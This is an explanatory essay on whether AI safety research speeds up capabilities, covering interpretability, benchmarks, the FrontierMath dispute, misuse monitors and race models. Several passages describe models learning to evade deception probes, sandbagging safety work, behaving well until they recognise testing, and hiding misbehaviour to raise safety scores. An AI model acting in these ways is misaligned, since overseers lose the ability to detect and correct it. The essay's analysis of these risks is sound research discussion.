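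*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues more broadly that understanding networks helps improve them. Its main example is the long study of attention, including "attention sinks", the tendency of models to direct a large share of their attention to the first few words of a text even when these matter little. This is good evidence that insight can raise capabilities but weak evidence that safety research has done so, because much of the work was informal analysis by people who wanted better models.

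A more direct case is Goodfire, a company that wants to use interpretability to control what models learn. Its February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes a model trained on arithmetic written in the voice of a pirate. The model gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire breaks each training update into parts, labels them in ordinary language and tries to keep only the arithmetic. Deleting the pirate part fails because the model finds another way to learn it, but the company reports algorithms that work for relatively simple behaviours.

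Goodfire expects this to let developers decide which values a model picks up from its training data, which is a safety aim, and to let models learn more from fewer examples. Learning from fewer examples would help with almost any task, and if it works on large models, it would be a far bigger capability externality than H3.

The first demonstration, in Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, concerns hallucinations, or made-up facts. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal state, estimates whether a claim is likely to be true, and this estimate becomes the reward in reinforcement learning. The probe reads a frozen copy of the model, so training cannot simply alter the internal signals it uses. Goodfire reports that this halved hallucinations and that the probe still detected them in the trained model.

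These are the company's own figures. A model that invents fewer facts is both safer and easier to sell, so the result could count as a negative alignment tax or as a capability externality. It is unclear whether any leading developer trains its main models this way, though the commercial appeal is obvious. Goodfire argues that good debugging tools might have let OpenAI trace the cause of GPT-4o's flattery before release, because OpenAI's testers had already felt that something was off. The same tools would also help a developer find out why a model is bad at geometry.

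Using interpretability in training could also make it unreliable as a safety check. If developers train a model until a probe detects no deception, the probe may no longer be able to detect it. Goodfire suggests training with one set of techniques and testing with another. That would help only if a model that learns to evade the first set does not also evade the second, and nobody has shown this for a model with any skill at deception.

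This product would not exist without interpretability research, so the link is much closer than with H3. But developers can also reduce hallucinations with better data or by using another model to check the facts, and Goodfire has not yet shown how much its method adds at the scale of a leading model.

### The argument over publishing

H3 prompted interpretability researchers to argue about what they should publish. Those in favour of caution pointed out that many more people work on capabilities than on safety, so a finding useful for both will mostly serve capabilities, and that nobody can take back an idea once it is online. They took little reassurance from the fact that interpretability had done little for capabilities so far, because it had done little for safety either, and once it is good enough to help with safety, it will probably help with capabilities too.

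Their opponents answered the point about numbers by arguing that if capabilities researchers already have many ways to make progress, one more adds little, but safety researchers who have no workable approach may gain a great deal from their first. They also argued that past advances in capability had come mostly from trial and error by people who understood little of what happened inside their models. Secrecy, they said, would deprive a small field of the criticism and recruits it needed, and its students of their academic careers.

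Some proposed a compromise in which researchers show a risky result to a few trusted colleagues before considering a safety forum, a preprint or a conference. Others wanted to study safer questions, such as how a model represents its values, and avoid general ones, such as how a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. Answering the general question might make models easier to inspect but also cheaper to run. However, researchers who study only known problems may miss others.

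The case for publishing ordinary results looks stronger. Several years of open research had produced one well-documented architecture idea and its descendants, which is a small downside if interpretability matters for safety at all. This record is weaker evidence about rare major discoveries, which were what mostly worried the cautious side.

### Benchmarks as targets

Hendrycks himself helped create three of the best-known tests of AI capability. MMLU (2020) covers 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law. MATH followed in 2021. Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in January 2025, has about 2,500 expert-level questions.

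Only the last had something like a safety aim, which was to give researchers and policymakers a clear idea of what AI can do. Hendrycks and his co-authors presented MATH as a challenge for machine learning. They wrote that making models bigger would not be a practical way to solve it, and that progress would probably need new algorithms from the wider research community. They also went well beyond measurement by publishing worked solutions to the problems and a large extra dataset for teaching models mathematics.

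AI developers used both of Hendrycks's benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used 12,000 of the 12,500 MATH problems for training, including 4,500 from the original test set. The 500 they held back became a standard benchmark called MATH-500. OpenAI's system scored 78.2% on it by choosing among more than a thousand solutions to each problem. In 2025, DeepSeek's R1 scored 97.3% without choosing among multiple solutions. For several years, announcements of new language models regularly reported MMLU scores.

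It is harder to say whether the tests sped up progress. In 2021 professional forecasters expected the best score on MATH to be about 13% by the middle of 2022. Minerva, a Google model trained on a large amount of scientific and mathematical text, scored 50%. MATH may have encouraged Google to build it, but any list of language models' weaknesses would have done the same, and OpenAI had published its own set of maths word problems in 2021. The benchmark also let people forecast progress and find out that they had underestimated it, which was useful to anyone trying to prepare for faster progress.

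Early results on Humanity's Last Exam show that a benchmark can reveal progress it did not cause. Leading models scored below 10% at first, partly because the exam excluded questions that such models could answer. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI announced a research tool that scored 26.6%. OpenAI can hardly have built the tool in response to the exam, so the jump reflects progress already under way. Later gains are harder to interpret because developers had time to target the exam.

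MATH is the most likely of the three to have raised capabilities, because it provided training data as well as a test. But competition problems with solutions were easy to find online, and a company that wanted a maths benchmark could have put one together within months.

### The dispute over FrontierMath

A benchmark can also help a developer privately. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced its model o3 and reported a score of 25.2%, up from a previous best of 2.0%. The public learned the same day that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. According to The Decoder, the 60-plus mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know of OpenAI's role, and most believed only Epoch would use their work. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch apologised after one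 of its contractors complained online.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. OpenAI can see all the problems and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising when it published the statement. Epoch may test any company's models but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems. Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI in public. It could have told the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and it admits that it should have done this more systematically.

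OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train on the problems. Critics worried more that a developer with a private copy of a test can run it on many small experimental models and keep whichever changes raise the score, without training on the questions. An outside tester who reports one score for each finished model gives the developer far less guidance. Some critics were angry because they believed contributors had meant to build a warning system for dangerous progress.

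The difficulty of the problems probably limited the benefit to OpenAI, at least at first. A score of 2% on 250 problems means five correct answers, and the small models used in quick experiments would presumably have got fewer. A developer cannot use a test to rank models that all fail it. The test became useful for guiding research only when OpenAI's models could solve a fair share of the problems, around the time of o3. By then OpenAI also had plenty of other hard mathematics to test its models on.

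Some defenders of FrontierMath accepted that it might speed up AI a little but thought it was still worthwhile, because the world needs to know what AI will soon be able to do. That is a good argument for measuring capabilities but a much weaker one for giving one developer the answers, since the public would have learned just as much from a test that Epoch kept to itself. Epoch may not have been able to create the benchmark without OpenAI's money, but it had approached several potential funders, and a smaller test without OpenAI's access might have been possible.

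### Directions that stayed out of capability work

Anomaly detection, or out-of-distribution detection, has done little for general capabilities, as expected. It also seems to have had little direct influence on the chatbots most people use. A chatbot has to accept almost any text, so an unusual request is seldom a reason to stop. Manufacturers use software that flags odd-looking parts on a production line, but statisticians were working on that problem long before anyone called it AI safety.

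Monitors for misuse have contributed less to capabilities. Anthropic developed classifiers that screen conversations for help with weapons of mass destruction, and used them to protect Claude Opus 4 at its release in May 2025. Google researchers have reported that their work on probes informed similar protections for Gemini. These monitors require extra computation and do not make the underlying model more capable, so they resemble Team A's file-deletion monitor more than Team B's planning training. The probes also come from interpretability research, which has therefore produced both a training tool and a safeguard that does not change the model.

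The companies adopted these monitors because they feared a particular harm and, in Anthropic's case, because company policy required protection against it. Nobody had a comparable reason to install a better anomaly detector. Evidently, a safety method can reach users without improving the product if someone with power over the release wants it.

Every entry in the table's last column is a judgement, supported by much less evidence than the links are.

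| Direction | Safety aim | Use for capabilities | Evidence for the link | Without the safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process supervision | Reasoning that people can follow and approve | Better maths; choosing among solutions | Strong: measured gains and a public dataset | Similar reasoning models, trained on final answers |
| Induction heads and H3 | Understanding what models do internally | A cheaper alternative to attention | Strong for inspiration, weak for size of effect | Probably a similar design somewhat later |
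| Interpretability in training | Control over what a model learns | Fewer made-up facts; perhaps faster learning | Direct, but from the company selling it | Other ways to reduce made-up facts |
| MMLU, MATH and Humanity's Last Exam | Mostly none stated; informing policy for the last | Targets, and training data from MATH | Strong for use, weak for acceleration | Other benchmarks, many of them internal |
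| FrontierMath | For some supporters, warning of rapid progress | Private testing by OpenAI | Access confirmed; use in guiding research unknown | Other hard problems, with less public information |
| Anomaly detection | Noticing unfamiliar inputs | Almost none | – | Little change to chatbots |
| Misuse monitors | Blocking help with weapons | Almost none | – | Weaker protection, or later releases |

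## Should safety researchers avoid work that makes AI more useful?

Anthropic and Google deployed misuse monitors even though the monitors didn't improve the product. But RLHF was adopted much more widely, largely because customers liked the models it produced. Critics of the criterion conclude that it discourages safety researchers from doing the work most likely to have an effect.

### More useful or more capable

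Christiano and Hendrycks argued about this on a forum shortly after ChatGPT came out. Christiano thought that almost any safety work on real problems would make AI more valuable. Many businesses can't use machine learning because it is unreliable, so a method that made it robust in practice would sell. He thought honesty research had an even larger commercial effect, since companies like Google are reluctant to release systems that confidently state falsehoods.

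Hendrycks answered that he distinguished general capabilities from commercial value. For example, training an image classifier to resist adversarial attacks lowers its accuracy on ordinary images, though some customers might pay for the resistance. If robustness research ever became the best way to raise ordinary accuracy, he expected many capabilities researchers to take it up, and he thought safety researchers should then work on something else.

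The test, as Hendrycks meant it, permits a lot of work that makes AI more useful. The boundary is much less clear for language models, because the x-risk sheet's general goals include helpfulness and following clear instructions, which are most of what people want from a chatbot.

Christiano also disliked using a safety-capabilities ratio. He would rather have 10 units of safety and one of capability than one unit of safety and none of capability, if both took similar labour. A literal ratio ranks the second option higher, because dividing by zero capability gives an infinite score. With the weight *w* from the two invented projects, the first option is better whenever 10 − *w* exceeds 1, so for any *w* below 9. Christiano wanted people to argue about that trade-off with rough calculations, and said he had not seen reasonable ones that supported so much concern about capability externalities.

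### Adoption

A safety method only helps if developers use it. Suppose method X raises a model's safety score by 20 points but lowers its capability score by 5, and one developer in ten would adopt it. Method Y raises safety by 8 points and capability by 5, and nine in ten would adopt it. Averaged over all developers, X adds 2 points of safety and removes 0.5 points of capability, while Y adds 7.2 points of safety and 4.5 of capability. Y is the better choice as long as *w*, the harm from a point of capability relative to the benefit of a point of safety, is below about 1.

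Hendrycks and Mazeika accept much of this reasoning. They expect the people who build future AI systems to weigh the benefits of each safety feature against its drawbacks, and they want researchers to start reducing the capability loss from such features now. They and their critics both approve of safety methods that leave capabilities unchanged, but they disagree about methods that also make AI more capable.

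A method can also be adopted without commercial appeal. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that decision-makers in a crisis tend to pick from ideas that are already available. They suggest that by the time a crisis comes, anomaly detection could be simple and reliable enough for a regulator to require it.

Andrew Critch, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), bases a strategy on this. He uses the term "governance demand" for social and political pressure on AI companies, such as the demand that their systems be fair. A company can easily dismiss such a demand as unrealistic if the necessary technique is ten years of research away, but less easily if the technique already exists. Critch thinks that preparing solutions before the demand arrives is the most important thing a computer scientist can do to prevent an existential catastrophe.

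That route depends on somebody eventually making the demand. Companies will adopt a profitable method without pressure, which is an advantage if dangerous AI may arrive before regulations do. But companies also have good reason to invent profitable methods themselves, so a safety researcher who supplies one may only save them some time.

### Learning by doing

Christiano also worried about what safety researchers would fail to learn. In his essay on RLHF, he warned against a safety field whose members stay away on purpose from every problem whose solution would make AI more useful, and perhaps do no engineering at all.

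Paul Christiano thought that a lack of engineering practice was already distorting people's judgement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), often dismissed safety plans as too complicated to work. Christiano replied that engineers get complicated things working by taking small steps, and that some of the dismissed plans were not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters.

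Christiano also thought it unwise to delay AI by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public turns against them. He allowed that such lobbying might make sense for someone who wants lower taxes, but thought it would probably backfire for someone who wants taxes to do less damage to society.

The comparison is fair, but it doesn't settle much. People who want AI to develop more slowly are in the same position as people who want lower taxes, and Christiano concedes that the tactic might work for the latter. Also, a safety researcher who leaves RLHF to others is only declining to give companies work they would otherwise pay for, not lobbying against anything.

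The argument from experience is better, but people sometimes conclude too much from it. Adversarial robustness and anomaly detection both involve plenty of engineering and do well on the capability-externality test. Christiano's warning applies to a community that avoids *every* useful problem, a stricter rule than the one Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed.

Researchers can also gain experience with useful systems without selling them. According to Christiano, Anthropic trained an assistant very similar to ChatGPT long before its release and used it for research with almost no publicity, even though the company believed demonstrations would help it raise money. He thought critics should object to labs deliberately generating hype, not to safety research that makes products more viable.

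OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* draws a broader conclusion from the value of experience. It describes safety as a science in which researchers learn from gradual deployment, and calls for tests in the real world as well as the laboratory. Deployment does reveal problems that developers miss, as it did with GPT-4o's flattery. But OpenAI has a financial interest in this view because it earns its money from deployment, and learning this way has all the competitive effects of a product launch.

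Christiano wanted researchers working on human feedback to show that each project addressed an important failure, such as a model giving a wrong answer when it seems to have the information to give the right one. He did not think that such research was automatically good for safety. His test is also a criterion for choosing problems, and it does not require measuring capability.

### Access to capable systems

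A model has to be fairly capable before it can mislead the person checking its work, so researchers need a capable model to observe this failure. Some see that as a reason to help build one. One forum commenter compared AI to nuclear fusion, where he thinks nobody can separate safety research from research on getting the reactor to work.

Hendrycks and Mazeika considered this objection in 2022. They replied that researchers already had many important and neglected problems to work on that did not require better models, while advancing general capabilities was "obviously not neglected". Safety researchers could therefore wait for the rest of the field to improve the models and then study them.

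Christiano disagreed with Hendrycks about much else but found this fairly convincing. He thought safety researchers should not build bigger models sooner just to study them sooner, because deliberately raising capabilities has a much larger effect than raising them by accident. He also thought most of the apparent benefit of starting early comes from making the easy discoveries first, which someone could make just as well later. He found OpenAI's and Anthropic's opposing arguments unpersuasive, but did not think the question was close to settled.

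He distinguished this rule, which only delays work until a better model is available, from a rule against all work with capability externalities. The second rule would permanently exclude problems that may hold some of the easiest discoveries in safety.

Waiting does have a disadvantage. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves urge researchers to build in safety early, and cite a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense which estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions happen early in a system's development. If AI is similar, researchers who wait for a finished model will miss most of these decisions. This matters less if each generation of models resembles the last, because researchers can use what they learn from one to inform early decisions about the next.

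The other difficulty is that Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice works only if the companies that build the most capable models let safety researchers examine them closely enough. A company that lets outsiders query a model may not let them retrain it or inspect its internals.

### The size of the safety field

Some critics think the worry is exaggerated because few people work on safety. Christiano estimated that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and none cared about capability externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He reasoned that even 10% more people working directly on capabilities would speed it up by only about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and computing power limits what they can do. Safety researchers would have a smaller effect, since they aren't trying to speed up progress.

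A 1% acceleration is less than four days a year. If safety researchers make up 1% of the field rather than 10%, the same reasoning gives less than nine hours. Christiano called this a rough argument and said people should look at the facts of each case.

The share of researchers who work on safety depends on whom one counts. Ngo (2024), in *Defining alignment research*, calls some of the published comparisons very misleading, because most machine learning researchers improve performance in some narrow domain and do little to bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) closer. If there were 1,000 safety researchers and 100,000 others, of whom only 5,000 worked on general capabilities, safety researchers would be about 1% of the field but 17% of the people whose work bears on advanced AI. The small percentages people quote may therefore understate how much safety work could advance capabilities.

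An average can also hide a few large effects. One participant in the forum discussion thought an unusual share of the most valuable ideas in AI, such as RLHF, came from people concerned about safety. Christiano disagreed because he thought AI researchers consistently overrate clever ideas and underrate spending more money on bigger models. He thought people concerned about safety had plausibly accelerated AI mainly by correcting this mistake sooner, especially when OpenAI trained GPT-3. But they did that deliberately, so it was not a side effect of safety research.

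The argument from size is good evidence that safety research as a whole is worthwhile, because the entire field's spillover is small compared with what the field might achieve. The argument is less useful for choosing between two projects, because each researcher contributes only a tiny part of both the field's safety gains and its capability gains, which leaves the comparison between those gains unchanged.

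### Attempts to redraw the line

Other critics object to the distinction between safety and capabilities. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it was "a false dichotomy" to talk about the two separately. He said they were correlated in many ways, and that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. But he also said that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase.

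Altman's standard is close to the balance standard Hendrycks and Mazeika had proposed a year earlier, and checking it also requires distinguishing safety progress from capability progress. His version is easier to satisfy because it compares rates of progress. Suppose safety and capability both start at zero. In the first year, safety advances by 1 unit and capability by 4. In the second, safety advances by 2 and capability by 6. The ratio of safety progress to capability progress has improved from 0.25 to 0.33, but capability's lead has grown from 3 units to 7.

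*Safety isn't safety without a social model*, a forum post, rejects the distinction for nearly the opposite reason. It argues that advances in safety and alignment "almost always shorten AI timelines". Tools for understanding a model help its developers work faster, and a truthful AI can give truthful answers to someone building an unsafe one. If this is right, very little research passes the strict version of the test, and a researcher can't make humanity safer just by choosing a topic labeled "safety".

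Ngo proposes replacing the distinction between "alignment" and "capabilities" research. He thinks the two terms describe AI systems well but research badly, partly because nobody can reliably predict where a discovery will be useful. Charles Darwin, for example, studied barnacles and finches and arrived at principles that govern all life. In AI, methods that help people catch a model's mistakes can also produce better training data. Methods for extracting what a model has learned might yield knowledge about proteins from AlphaFold, which DeepMind built to predict their shapes.

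Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Those who consider alignment extremely hard tend to see most existing research as useless or harmful, while those closer to mainstream machine learning approve of much more of it. A test based on effects can't resolve that disagreement, because people would score the same effect differently.

Ngo would therefore sort research by its approach. He prefers work on the worst things a model might do over work on its average performance, since rare misbehaviour is what alignment researchers most want to prevent. He also prefers science to engineering, especially the study of what happens inside a model. He compares today's machine learning to psychology in the 1950s, when behaviourists studied what animals did and refused to speculate about their minds. His table gives a central example of each combination:

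| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling (training bigger models) | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| Science of behaviour | Optimisation science (how training works) | Scalable oversight | AI control (limiting the damage a hostile model could do) |
| Science of cognition | Concept-based interpretability (finding human concepts in a model) | Mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model computes its answers) | Agent foundations (the mathematical theory of agents) |

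Ngo classifies work near the bottom right as alignment research and work near the top left as capabilities research, with a spectrum in between. He admits the exact placements are subjective.

The results overlap a good deal with the 2022 list of open problems, which also favoured adversarial robustness and transparency. Researchers can apply Ngo's scheme before they have any results, but it judges work by its approach, which is only a proxy for its effect. For example, Goodfire's attempts to control what a model learns from its training data rely on studying the model's internals, which Ngo favours, but they could still have a large capability externality.

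A reviewer of Ngo's post gave a better reason to expect the proxy to work. Deep understanding of how AI systems work will often help capabilities too, but it is more necessary for alignment. Developers can usually advance capabilities with shallow methods, by trying things and keeping whatever works, and such methods are unlikely to be enough for alignment. The reviewer added that research should also cover the human side, because people are often unsure what they want from an AI.

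### Leaving useful work to industry

Critch reached similar advice in 2020 without worrying much about acceleration. He thought companies would pay for commercially useful safety work anyway, so people who cared about existential risk should do something else. He gave each research area scores out of 10, which he described as entirely subjective. Here are six of the ten areas he considered:

| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
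|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar inputs | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Training several AI agents together | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

In the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch discussed which alignment problems industry would solve by itself. He expected preference learning, which includes RLHF, to be one of them. That prediction looks right, since every large AI company was working on it within three years. He expected the same of robustness because companies cannot sell products that fail whenever conditions change.

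Critch did not think neglect alone made an area valuable, so he scored the areas separately for helpfulness. He was most interested in problems involving many people and many AI systems, which he thought alignment research mostly ignored.

The neglect argument and the capability-externality test often give the same advice, because companies pay for general capabilities more readily than for almost anything else. They come apart when a piece of work is profitable but adds no general capability, or the reverse:

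| Work | Adds general capability? | Will companies fund it anyway? | Advice from the test | Advice from neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a chatbot more helpful | Yes | Yes | Avoid | Leave to industry |
| Filtering offensive images | No | Yes | Acceptable | Leave to industry |
| Theory that might inspire a new kind of AI | Perhaps | No | Avoid, or keep private | Worth considering |
| Tracing who is responsible for an AI's decision | No | Mostly not | Good | Good |

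Agent foundations belongs in the third row. According to Ngo, MIRI kept its research in this area secret because it thought the results might advance capabilities. Critch considered the area extremely neglected and saw little need for secrecy, since researchers struggle to communicate fundamental theory even when they try. He wanted people to apply the results to topics such as fairness and accountability, but was less sure that using them to speed up machine learning would be good.

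The two arguments also concern different questions. Let *S* be a project's safety gain, *C* its capability gain, *w* the weight given to capability gains, and *q* the fraction of both gains that other people would have produced anyway. The project's net value is then (1 − *q*)(*S* − *wC*). The sign of *S* − *wC* determines whether the project does good or harm, and 1 − *q* only scales the effect. At a weight of 0.5, the planning training from the invented example is worth 2.5 points, or 0.25 if others would have done 90% of it. At a weight of 1, it does 5 points of harm, or 0.5 if others would have done 90% of it.

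Neglect is too coarse a criterion when people apply it to whole areas, because a crowded area can still contain neglected work. In one forum discussion, a participant suggested leaving RLHF to capabilities researchers, who had to work it out for their products anyway, while safety researchers studied how it would fail. Another agreed in general but pointed to Redwood Research, a safety non-profit that was trying to make a reward model almost never miss a harmful output. Companies probably wouldn't pursue that degree of reliability.

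Hendrycks and Mazeika also tell researchers to consider how neglected a problem is, along with its importance and the chance of making progress. They expect problems that do not suit companies' short-term interests to be more neglected. Hendrycks advises leaving robustness research if capabilities researchers ever enter it in large numbers. That advice follows at least as much from the fact that robustness would no longer be neglected as from the danger of helping capabilities researchers.

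### When AI systems do the safety research

If AI systems do safety research themselves, a more capable model might find methods that people would have missed or found years later. The arguments above leave out this possible benefit, because they all treat capability as either harmful or irrelevant to safety research, except as something to study.

Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) compares the capability frontier, which is the most capable AI a developer has built so far, with the safety range, which is the most capable AI the developer could handle safely. Things go wrong if the frontier moves beyond the range. Each can grow through a feedback loop, because better AI can help build still better AI, and safe AI can help make the next system safe. Carlsmith wants people to use the safety loop to outpace the capability loop or to restrain it.

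Suppose the frontier starts at 10 and grows 10% a month, while the safety range starts at 12 and grows 5% a month. The frontier overtakes the range after 3.9 months. Now suppose a research project immediately raises the frontier by 2%, but also makes AI systems better at safety research, so that the range grows 6% a month. The frontier then overtakes the range after 4.4 months, and the project was worth its capability externality. But if the same improvement also makes the frontier grow 11% a month, it overtakes the range after only 3.5 months.

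The example depends on whether better research ability helps safety more than it helps capabilities. Question 12 of the x-risk sheet lists recursive self-improvement among the general goals, so a project that builds a better automated researcher would probably fail the capability-externality test. A project that gives safety work to an existing model would pass, because it does not make the model more capable. This second kind of project fits well with Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to let others advance capabilities and then use the results.

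Carlsmith thinks AI labour will be most valuable in a "sweet spot", where systems are capable enough to transform safety research but still unable to overpower humanity. A pause at that point would allow months of AI research, while an earlier pause would allow only months of human research. He does not conclude that people should race to reach it. He thinks earlier restraint might make later restraint easier by giving people practice, and he is sceptical of plans to advance quickly towards dangerous capabilities and stop at the last moment.

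He takes several objections seriously. People may be unable to tell good safety research from bad. A power-seeking model may deliberately do worse work on safety than on other tasks. Any model capable enough to help may already be capable enough to take over. He also lists capability externalities, but only in a footnote among lesser practical worries. MIRI's leaders were more pessimistic, and thought humans would have to enhance their own intelligence before attempting to solve alignment.

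Some readers doubted the model. One asked whose frontier and safety range it describes, since everyone's survival may depend on the least careful developer. Carlsmith replied that he had mentioned this complication elsewhere and had deliberately kept the picture simple. Another reader saw no reason to expect AI to help safety research as much as capabilities research, and did not believe in a safety loop comparable to the capability loop.

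People who favour racing towards AGI can use the same reasoning. If progress on alignment depends on more capable models, both to study and to do the research, then slowing AI down also slows alignment and gains little. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe this argument in *Against racing to AGI*, but they oppose racing. They contend that it would make technical safety research less likely to succeed, because a developer who puts speed first has to be willing to give up some safety.

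Another problem with the argument for racing is that safety researchers need time to study capable models as well as access to them. Suppose a safety team needs ten months of experiments with each generation of models. If a new generation arrives every year, the team can finish. If one arrives every four months, the team gets better models sooner but never finishes its work on any of them. The need for capable models is therefore a reason to want good access to each generation, but not a reason to develop new generations faster.

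A company that plans to automate safety research also doesn't always give that work the resources it needs. OpenAI planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that it disbanded the team responsible in 2024, and that the team reportedly never received the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised.

There is little evidence on whether safety or capabilities research is easier to automate. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suspect that safety research may be harder to accelerate because safety is harder to measure. An automated researcher can try thousands of changes and keep those that raise a score, but a safety score can rise because a model has learned to hide its misbehaviour. Chan and colleagues also point out that researchers might use the time AI saves them on routine tasks to check its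 work or to advance capabilities further.

Chan and colleagues want AI companies to track how much AI speeds up safety research compared with capabilities research. The easiest ways are to test AI systems separately on tasks from each kind of research, and to ask staff on both kinds of team how much faster AI makes them. A randomised trial that compares people working with and without AI is more reliable but takes more work. Chan and colleagues reported that, as of March 2026, it was unclear whether AI tools raised productivity as much on safety teams as on other teams.

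## Can safety research do harm without advancing capabilities?

Some critics think the criterion is too lenient, though most call it too strict, because a project can add nothing to general capabilities and still make a disaster more likely. Developers may release a system sooner if it looks safer, or respond to a safety gain by taking more risk. A method that makes a model obey will also work for anyone who controls the model.

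### Earlier and wider release

Research that stops household robots from killing babies may not make the robots more capable, but it makes them a product that people will buy.

A company has reason to hold back a dangerous system, since customers will not buy it and its managers do not want to die. The managers may still release it too early, either because they underestimate the danger or because they give little weight to everyone else who bears it, including future generations. For example, they might release a system once they think the risk of catastrophe is below 10%, although humanity would do better to wait until it is below 1%. If safety research then lowers the risk from 15% to 8%, the company releases the system, and people face an 8% risk that they would otherwise have avoided, at least for a while.

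Whether a system will be released is seldom certain. Let *p* be the chance of release and *r* the risk if the system is released. The total risk is then *p* × *r*. If research lowers *r* from 15% to 8% but raises *p* from 40% to 90%, the total risk rises from 6% to 7.2%. If *p* instead rises from 60% to 90%, the total risk falls from 9% to 7.2%.

Whether safety research can do harm without advancing capabilities depends largely on how AI systems fail. If a slightly better aligned system does slightly less damage, all safety research helps, even when the system is still unsafe at release. But systems might instead behave well until they gain some particular ability, such as recognising when someone is testing them, and then fail completely. Research on today's models could then make successive generations profitable without helping to prevent that failure, and their success would persuade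 companies that the next system was safe too. The outlook is worst if preventing the failure is also very hard and the people in charge don't know it. If it is only moderately hard, a little more research might determine whether anyone solves the problem in time, and the same work looks extremely valuable.

Companies have little reason to fund theory about much more powerful systems, so outsiders add more by working on it. This neglected research could also do more harm, however, if it supplies a missing step that makes a nearly general system profitable but leaves it unsafe.

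The misuse monitors on Claude Opus 4 are probably the clearest real example of research that made a release easier without raising capability. ChatGPT is a more famous example but a less clear one, because RLHF also improved its answers. No one has shown that total risk went up in either case.

Hendrycks and Woodside accept that safer-looking systems are more likely to reach the market, but they think that worrying about every effect of this kind "proves too much". Any discussion of existential risk draws attention to AI and might attract investment, but they see no reason to give up on safety or keep it secret because of that. This is a good answer to the complaint that safety work brings dangerous AI slightly closer. It is less convincing when a developer is almost ready to release an unsafe system, because a small improvement in safety could then lead the developer to release it.

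### Risk compensation in a race

Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces an interactive model of AI competition, notes that this usually reduces, but does not eliminate, the benefit of seat belts and bicycle helmets. AI companies have an additional reason to take more risk, since doing so may help them beat their rivals.

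Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, model two rival states that each want to be the first to use a powerful technology, such as an AI weapon. The model has these variables:

- *K* is how well a state understands the technology, from level 1 to level 3. In each period, a state below level 3 moves up a level with probability *α*. At level 3 the technology is safe and always works.
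- *C* is the capability of the version a state uses, from 0 (waiting) up to its own *K*.
- *δ*₀ is the chance of disaster when a state below level 3 uses the most capable version it can build, and *δ*₁ is the smaller chance when it uses a version one level lower.
- *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ are the chances that a version of capability 1 or 2 fails harmlessly.
- *e* is the enmity between the states. Losing the race costs a state *e*, which is less than 1. A disaster costs both states 1, and winning costs nothing.

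The state with the more capable version tries first, and its rival tries only if that attempt fails harmlessly. If the versions are equally capable, the order is random.

Suppose both states are at level 2, with the values that Stafford and colleagues use for one of their charts: *α* = 25%, *δ*₁ = 5%, *σ*₁ = 50%, *σ*₂ = 5% and *e* = 0.3. If both use the cautious version (*C* = 1), the chance of disaster in the first period is 5% + 50% × 5% = 7.5%. If both attempts fail harmlessly, the states try again, and including the risk from these later attempts brings the total chance of disaster to 8.7%.

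Each state's expected loss is 0.087 from disaster plus 0.137 from the chance of losing, or 0.224 in total. A state that switches to the powerful version (*C* = 2) while its rival stays cautious gets the first try and rarely needs a second. Its expected loss is about *δ*₀ + 0.014. Switching therefore lowers its expected loss whenever *δ*₀ is below about 21%. The rival reasons the same way, so both switch.

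| Chance of disaster with the powerful version (*δ*₀) | What both states use | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | The cautious version | 8.7% |
| 20% | The powerful version | 21% |
| 8% | The powerful version | 8.4% |

Research that makes the powerful version slightly safer, lowering *δ*₀ from 22% to 20%, more than doubles the total risk. The total risk doesn't fall below its starting level until *δ*₀ drops to about 8%. Yet this research would pass even the strict capability-externality test, because it doesn't enable either state to build anything it couldn't build before.

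More generally, better safety knowledge raises the total risk if it lowers *δ*₀ past the point at which the rivals stop being cautious, but not far enough to make up for the lost caution. Stafford and colleagues prove that such a point exists for two equally advanced states, provided that the cautious version is safe enough and works neither too rarely nor too often. More hostile rivals give up caution at a higher *δ*₀, so they are more likely to be using the powerful version already, in which case making it safer reduces the risk. Stafford and colleagues suggest autonomous weapons as an example. Major military powers have held back from fielding fully autonomous robots for fear of horrific mistakes, and a partial improvement in safety might persuade them to go ahead.

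The result is less alarming than it looks in the table. The jump is sharp partly because the states' only options are to use one of two versions or wait. The calculation also assumes that the rivals settle on the safest behaviour that neither has a reason to abandon. At 22% they could equally well both be using the powerful version, with neither having a reason to stop, and the improvement to 20% would then help.

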